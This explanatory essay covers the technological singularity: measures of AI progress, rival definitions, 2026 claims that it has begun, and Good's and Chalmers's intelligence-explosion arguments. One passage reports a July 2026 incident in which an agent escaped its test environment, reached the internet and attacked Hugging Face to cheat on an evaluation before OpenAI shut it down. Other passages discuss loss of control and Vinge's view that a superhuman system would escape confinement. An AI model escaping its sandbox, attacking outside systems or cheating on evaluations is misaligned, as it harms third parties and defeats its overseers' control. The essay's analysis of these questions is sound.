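# The technological singularity: what the term means and whether an intelligence explosion could be controlled

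## How AI progress is produced and measured

The term "technological singularity" covers several claims about the future of technology. The most discussed is that AI systems will improve AI faster and faster until people can no longer control the result. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how companies build AI models, what they spend on them, and how to tell whether one model is better than another.

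### From text to a working model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its competitors, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first pretrain the model by feeding it an enormous quantity of text and computer code. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The loss measures the remaining error, so a lower loss is better. The model learns some chemistry without being taught it as a subject, because knowing chemistry helps it predict the text of chemistry textbooks.

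Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text, not one that does what a user asks. Further training closes much of that gap. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, points out that this method suits programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is less suited to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example. AI research includes plenty of both kinds of work, and much of the disagreement about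 self-improvement stems from the difference between them.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Building and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use training compute to build a model and experimental compute to try new methods on smaller models before committing months of chip time to them. They use inference compute to run finished models for customers and for their own staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%.

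Developers can improve a model by using more chips or by using them more efficiently, through improved model designs, cleaner data or smarter training procedures. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of ability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles the efficiency. Their simplest example is GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match its pretraining loss by a factor of 700, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

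Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Suppose a developer doubles its chips and also triples its efficiency. It now has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute, meaning that it can train a model for which the old methods would have needed six times as many chips. How much extra ability a sixfold increase buys is a separate matter, which researchers study through scaling laws, fitted curves that relate compute to loss. (Usage of the term varies. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, apply "effective compute" to the amount needed to reach a fixed loss, which is the efficiency part alone.)

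Efficiency is harder to measure than the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the efficiency of the whole process of making a model grows by a factor of 3.5 to 10 a year. For pretraining alone, one estimate is a factor of 3 a year, while another is about 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Any single figure is a simplification, because a method can save a lot of compute in a very large training run and almost none in a small one.

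### Where AI enters its own development

Toner and colleagues split AI research into two kinds of job in their report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch training runs for crashes, and look for bugs and efficiency gains. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get compute.

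AI was first used in AI development for engineering work. At the workshop, one machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Models also help produce training material for other models. They filter data and grade answers at a scale no human staff could match, and an employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning. AI can also contribute through chip design, but more slowly, because a better design has no effect until a factory has made the chips.

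Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and setting strategy for whole research programmes. They knew of no benchmark (a standard test for AI models) for the top two levels. Eight months after their report, AI had advanced some way up this ranking. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

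These contributions form a loop. A capable model helps researchers find better training methods. These methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same chips produce a more capable model, which then helps with the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. The usual name for the process is recursive self-improvement, regardless of how much of the work people still do. In a slower loop, better models earn more revenue, which developers spend on chips.

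*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes research labour from total research effort in the core feedback loop of AI progress. More capability gives more research labour, which gives more total research effort, which gives more capability. Labour and effort differ because research also needs experimental compute. A company that doubles its number of automated researchers but keeps the same chips may get much less than double the research. A feedback loop alone is therefore not enough to show that progress will accelerate. AI has had feedback loops for a long time, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and the mathematician I. J. Good's inference from smarter machines to an "intelligence explosion" holds only if each pass through the loop yields enough to speed up the next.

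### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is then constant. If the yearly factor is *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 3.3 times | 7 months |
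| 10 times | 3.6 months |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. If training compute grew at that pace and efficiency tripled each year, effective compute, which is the product of the two, would grow roughly tenfold a year and double about every 3.6 months.

Progress accelerates in the sense that matters for the singularity when its doubling time shrinks. Exponential growth alone does not meet this standard, because the absolute gains get bigger while the percentage gain per month stays the same.

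### Two yardsticks for ability

AI ability has no natural unit, so calculating how fast it doubles requires choosing one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure using 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and security. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. A nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

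The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had each model attempt each task about eight times, and fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon should succeed only 20% of the time on tasks five times as long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The headline number is the 50% horizon, so a model fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

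GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between them, the horizon doubled about every seven months. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it does not mean that the model can do every job a person does in ten hours. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the project, and such people can be slow. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the regular maintainers. Models also did worse on what Kwa and colleagues call "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on tidy ones of the same length.

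The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

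Benchmark scores may also overstate how well AI handles ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons that benchmark scores would predict with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times longer than on Google's. The exact ratios may be unreliable because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from another index, but their direction fits METR's own finding about messy tasks.

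That other index is the second yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It answers a practical problem: benchmarks wear out. Once every leading model scores near 100%, a test can no longer separate them, and two models years apart may never have taken the same one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore stitched 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and looks for the values that best reproduce the scores:

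expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how steeply scores rise with capability near that point. In Epoch AI's example, two tests both have a difficulty of about 145. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the test with the gentle slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steep slope.

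Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20-point gap between those two models would equal about four doublings, or a factor of 16. The index also shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines, since developers can tune a model to popular ones. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding test but fell short on one that involved images.

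Because these measures can be roughly converted into one another, steady yearly gains on Epoch's index and exponential growth in the time horizon describe the same history. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating, so the shape of a curve may come from the choice of measure. Comparing the slope of one index in two periods is safer than reading much into the shape of a single curve, though the objection still partly applies.

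With those cautions, both measures point to rapid change. In late 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks of Kinniment and colleagues. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that progress there was about twice as fast as before. AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). OpenAI intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so companies and governments have to work out whether the loop can run away, and whether people could still steer it, while they are building it.

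## What people mean by the singularity

A runaway self-improvement loop is only one meaning of "the singularity", and some of the meanings conflict. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) collects sixteen definitions from other writers and leaves the seventeenth to the reader. These and later definitions use different combinations of five ideas: faster change, superhuman intelligence, unpredictability, infinite growth and loss of human control. Two people can therefore agree about everything AI did in 2026 and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

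### Von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of ever-faster technological change is older than the computer. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled to a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general.

The word "singularity" came into the subject through one sentence about the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial article, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam was paraphrasing, and he neither dated the conversation nor mentioned intelligent machines. The conversation was probably about civilisation as a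 whole, since just before describing it Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 1983 magazine piece that Danaylov quotes, Vinge compared the world after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no outsider can see into. This was partly a professional problem for Vinge, who complained that a writer could not set an intelligible story more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between.

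The fullest version is in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay first presented at a NASA symposium. Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than people, by one of four routes: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Following I. J. Good, he argued that such entities would speed up all progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities. The result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In the fuller text of the essay, that sentence begins "From the human point of view", so it refers to people losing control.

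Vinge borrowed von Neumann's word but changed its meaning to require superhuman intelligence, writing that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Ordinary progress, however fast, did not qualify. Without superhumanity, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge made loss of control part of the idea for two reasons. He thought governments could not forbid the technology, because each advance gives an economic or military edge to whoever adopts it. He also thought no one could safely confine a superhuman system, because a system that thinks a million times faster than its captors would eventually find a way out. But he thought people could have some influence over how the process starts. His 2003 notes to the same essay add that a transition lasting decades would be "much more amenable to planning" than one lasting a few hundred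 hours.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially, while people intuitively expect linear progress. He therefore predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and change would become so fast and deep as to be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". No point on an exponential curve stands out from the rest, so dating the singularity requires comparing the curve with something else, such as human abilities. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI at around 2029 and the merging of people with computers at around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

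That merger is central for Kurzweil. In *The Singularity*, another piece from 2001, he calls the new era a union of human and machine intelligence. If people become part of the superhuman system, it is not obvious who would lose control to whom. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Kurzweil's book for the idea of a singularity after which AI development is out of human control, but the definition Danaylov quotes from the book does not mention control. It describes a future period, neither utopian nor dystopian, in which change is so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life.

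### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/*x*, for example, grows without bound as *x* shrinks towards zero. A technological singularity in the strict mathematical sense would be a point where some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that AI ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The doubling times 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

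The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave a one-line growth equation whose solution becomes infinite at a finite date. Vinge's idea did not depend on infinite growth. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that the analogy is with a mathematical singularity, a place where some regularity breaks down, and added that nothing there has to become infinite. Kurzweil also rejected infinite growth in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec.

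Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects real AI ability to become infinite. Some conceptual or practical limit would take over first. On this reading, the infinity means that the model must fail before a certain date, though it may describe much of the rise accurately until then. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likewise treats endless acceleration as an idealisation. The common objection that nothing in nature grows forever is correct, but hardly anyone claims otherwise. The objection doesn't settle whether growth would stop just above human level or far beyond it.

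### Yudkowsky's three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste", and sorted the ideas into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School and leading advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely. |
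| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the world that follows will be different in kind. | Predicting a superhuman mind takes an equally capable mind, so that world is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it. |

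The core claims support one another. Someone can believe that change is speeding up, that it will produce superhuman minds, and that those minds will speed it up further. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that people can still make predictions about a world with superhuman AI, which contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that the curve keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. Those two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because saying that ability will surge far past the human level predicts what superhuman minds will do.

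The strong Event Horizon claim looks the weakest of these, because the outcome of a stronger player's behaviour can be quite easy to foresee even when the details are unpredictable. The standard illustration of the claim is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as it does, but a beginner who cannot guess a single move can still predict that it will win.

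Yudkowsky also sorts people less precisely than he sorts claims. Danaylov objects that Vinge belongs as much to the Intelligence Explosion school as to the Event Horizon school, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this, since he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity.

### Comparing the definitions

In the table below, "yes" means an idea is part of the definition, "no" means the definition or its author excludes it, and "open" means a singularity in this sense could happen with or without it. The table shows the three schools in their strong forms.

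| Definition | Faster change | Superhuman intelligence | Unpredictability | Infinite growth | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Yes | Open | Partly | Open | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | Yes | Yes | Open | No | Open |
| Mathematical singularity (Moravec) | Yes | Open | Open | Yes | Open |
| Accelerating Change | Yes | Open | No | Open | Open |
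| Event Horizon | Open | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| Intelligence Explosion | Yes | Yes | Open | No | Open |

Only Vinge's row has a "yes" in the last column. Under his definition, a transition that people controlled would not count as a singularity. The uncertain question is therefore whether superhuman intelligence would cause a runaway transition at all.

Under the other meanings in the table, control is a separate question that evidence could settle either way. AI research could speed up tenfold while people kept the ability to stop it. They could also lose that ability with no acceleration at all, for instance by handing important systems over to AI that they did not understand. Unpredictability does not necessarily mean loss of control either, since the owner of a chess program cannot predict its moves but can switch it off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same distinction,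 saying that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control". People can also fear losing control without using the term "singularity". Danaylov quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to "take control" at some stage but never mentioned a singularity.

### How Vinge's forecast has fared

Vinge made the most specific early forecast. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the body of the essay, he wrote more cautiously that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Ten years later, he still thought that range reasonable.

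The thirty years ended in 2023, when no AI system surpassed people in every area, though "technological means" is vague enough to dispute. The wider range stays open for another four years. By late 2026, AI had surpassed people at some very hard intellectual tasks but still trailed them at others, so the forecast remains unresolved. That is a good record for a prediction made in 1993, when most people had never used the internet.

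Vinge also wrote that if the singularity did not happen, either hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, or hardware would keep improving but programmers could not organise it into anything intelligent. In 2003 he suggested watching progress with large software projects and progress in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel computers. The second is a fair description of what happened, since today's AI models are neural networks, loosely inspired by brain cells, running on chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

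He half-jokingly proposed a law that in a world without a singularity, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. The steady gains on Epoch's capability index roughly fit this law, but the exponential growth of METR's time horizon does not.

Vinge was less accurate about the routes. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building AI from scratch, but no enhanced human has come close to what AI models can do. However, he counted teams of people and computers as amplification, and such teams produced some of the most impressive results of 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since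 1859.

### Altman's "gentle" singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the word a milder meaning in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, and says humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. Altman named "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly" as a favourite line in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived*.

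An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape. A traveller falling into a large black hole may notice nothing special when crossing the boundary. Vinge used the black hole as a metaphor for a future that nobody can see into, while Altman used it for a change that is already irreversible but feels ordinary to the people living through it. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated dispute over whether AI had reached it. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* finds several feedback loops in Altman's essay. For example, AI speeds up research, and the resulting AI and robots build the infrastructure for more powerful AI.

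Of the features in the table, Altman's version includes faster change and superhuman intelligence but not unpredictability, since the essay gives dates for its forecasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a transformation that begins while people are still in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that by default things would clearly not turn out fine, and that the essay was meant to convince readers that they would. His objection is fair when applied to the word "gentle", because a slow start is no evidence about how much control people will have later.

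Readers could check one claim in the essay. Altman expected AI to come up with new ideas in 2026 (Zeff, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*), and it did, most clearly in mathematics.

Altman's later statements are harder to check. He said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said on another podcast, released on December 6, that "we are on the eve of the singularity" and that AI companies would need common limits on how fast AI improves itself. In eighteen months, Altman had placed humanity past the event horizon, then inside the singularity, and then just short of it. Since AI did not regress during that time, he seems to be using the word for a general sense of momentum. No measurement could show which of the three statements was right.

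### The claims that it has begun

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected statements similar to Altman's in November. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the phrase "in the foothills of the singularity".

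Stripe supported its date with business figures. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service had more than doubled. Sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. An analysis of US census data found that the number of one-person firms had grown 20% since 2025, while the number of larger firms had changed little, which fits the idea that AI agents let people run a business alone. These figures all concern faster change and are not evidence about superhuman intelligence or control. A jump in a single year may also be a one-off gain from adopting new tools rather than the start of an acceleration.

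According to Kahn, Clark attributed to Vinge a definition in which AI speeds up scientific progress until people struggle to keep pace, so Clark's evidence would have to come from science. This definition keeps the speed in Vinge's own but leaves out the superhuman entities, which Vinge considered essential. It comes close to describing mathematics in late 2026. When OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers in October, mathematicians expected to need months or years to work through them. The first version of the Riemann proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, so machines had confirmed the proof before any person could read it. Within a week, however, people had partly caught up, as Luke Sernau and collaborators had produced a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter.

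VentureBeat took a middle position, saying that the world had crossed a threshold but was not yet in a "post-human" singularity, because human researchers still set the agenda and had to interpret the results. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, set a lower bar, arguing that AI now produces new knowledge, that some of it helps build better AI, and that this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about".

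One of Bauschard's examples is a proof by OpenAI about matrix multiplication, the basic operation in AI models. It lowered the known upper limit on the exponent, which describes how quickly the work grows with matrix size, from about 2.37 to 2.25. For very large matrices, doubling the size then multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. But the exponent describes growth as matrices become infinitely large, so the proof does not by itself reduce the computation needed to run today's models. The bigger problem is that Bauschard's definition is too easy to meet. Ord mentions an AI system that had already found a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022, so by Bauschard's standard the singularity would have been under way then.

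The sharpest disagreement over the term followed an incident in July 2026, the facts of which neither side disputed. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk, replying to a post that mentioned the incident among other AI advances, wrote "We are in the Singularity". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that for the word to apply, an AI would have to escape control, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. This agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI shut it down.

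Loose talk of this kind can change how people act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "social singularity" for a society that acts as if the technological singularity were already under way. This belief can speed up AI development, or it can lead people to restrict AI and so prevent the singularity they expected. Both reactions were visible in 2026. Stripe told its investors that it had been operating on the basis of a singularity since January, while Altman, who believed one was near, also called for limits.

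### Narrower terms, and what would test them

Many researchers now use narrower terms, but these have problems too. "Intelligence explosion", for example, has at least three current meanings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses it for AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it means AI building better AI, faster each time, which produces exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

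Of the three criteria, years of progress in months is the most useful for thinking about control, because it compares the speed of AI progress with the time that companies and governments need to react, without assuming that they will fail. Exponential growth is too weak a criterion, since METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019 and people have still been able to follow what was happening. Infinity is too strong, for the reasons Ord gives.

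The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" also varies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a narrow sense, in which AI writes better code and designs for its successors, and a wider one that also includes AI producing better training data and AI agents dividing work among themselves. Some writers use the term only when AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking whether progress would keep speeding up without more chips or human staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and point out that it could last for a while and then stop.

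Faster change is the easiest of the five ideas to test, provided that people first agree on what to measure. A participant in an early debate, preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, was unsure which measures of "progress" would be valid and tried out the growth rate of the world economy. By METR's measure, AI progress has already sped up, since the doubling time of the horizon has roughly halved, but that measure covers mostly software work. Testing a claim about civilisation as a whole, like von Neumann's, would require figures for economic output or something equally broad.

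The compression test needs a baseline as well as a measure. If models gained in three months what took two years at the 2024 pace, AI would be progressing eight times as fast, and "years into months" would be a fair description. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, which would fit two years of progress into about one, well short of an eightfold speedup.

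Researchers can test for superhuman intelligence by comparing AI with the best people in each field. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so one important exception shows that AI has not met it. Kurzweil's deadline is 2029 and Vinge's is 2030. Forecasters can partly test the claim of unpredictability by publishing dated predictions and checking whether their accuracy falls as AI improves. But the strong Event Horizon claim is about the world after superhuman AI, so accurate forecasting before then cannot refute it.

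No observation could confirm infinite growth, because a steep curve that never reaches infinity will fit any finite set of measurements just as well. Researchers can still test whether a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date predicts the next few measurements better than an exponential does.

Control can be tested in practical ways, such as by checking whether people can keep a system inside its limits, find out what it did and shut it off. In the Hugging Face incident, people failed to keep the system inside its limits but succeeded in shutting it off. Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to observe directly, because the leading companies keep adding chips and nobody sees how fast progress would be without them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of each link in the feedback loop separately. In September 2026 they judged that the loop was getting stronger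 but was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

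## The argument from smarter machines to an intelligence explosion

Decades before there was a feedback loop to measure, people argued that machine self-improvement would run away. Their argument starts from the idea of a superhuman machine and rests on no data, so its strength depends entirely on whether each step follows from the one before.

### Good's argument in steps

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, guessed that such a machine would rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's models do. His argument for an explosion takes only a few lines:

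1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

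Step 5 holds only if the machine is docile, a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Separately, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4, which Good called unquestionable, also requires the process to repeat. Ord notes that Good left this repetition implicit. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing reasoning. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that designs better than people do can design something better than itself. Its successor is an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it. This gives a sequence of increasingly smart machines,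 but the argument doesn't show how much smarter each one is than the last, or how long each takes to build.

Step 1 has another gap. Good compared the machine with any one person, but it takes thousands of people to build an AI model, and they rely on a century of other people's mathematics and engineering. A machine could be better at designing AI than any individual and still be worse at it than the whole field, unless its owners could run a great many copies of it.

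A parody shows that the form of the argument proves little. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience who suggested applying Good's reasoning to teaching. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity, including teaching teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, probably because pupils' brains have limits that no teacher can change. AI developers can change a model's size and design, so Good's conclusion may still be true, but it depends on facts about which limits can be changed.

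### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
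3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. These cautious timescales weaken his conclusion. Superintelligence that arrived thirty years after AI+ would satisfy it without compressing years of progress into months.

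Chalmers supported premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster, and that scientists could in principle copy a brain in a computer. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. The premise looks much more plausible now than it did then, although AI's uneven abilities make it hard to compare with an average person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent. Chalmers's fallback for this objection was that his argument does not need "intelligence" if some ability, such as programming, improves itself and other abilities people care about rise with it.

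Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This premise has held up best. Developers have kept improving their models in these ways, and the trend has not changed noticeably when a model passes human level at a task.

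The argument depends most on premise 3. Chalmers called the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and wrote δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He argued that each system will create another at least δ more intelligent than itself, so enough generations must produce superintelligence. He based this on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

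Suppose δ is a ratio instead of a fixed amount, so that each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. Starting from human level, it would take 49 generations to get there, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. At a generation a year, that would be about half a century of steady progress.

### Why "better" does not entail "ever faster"

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out because every step is at least δ. This reply keeps the argument valid, but the whole dispute is then about whether the proportionality thesis is true, that is, whether the steps will in fact stay that large.

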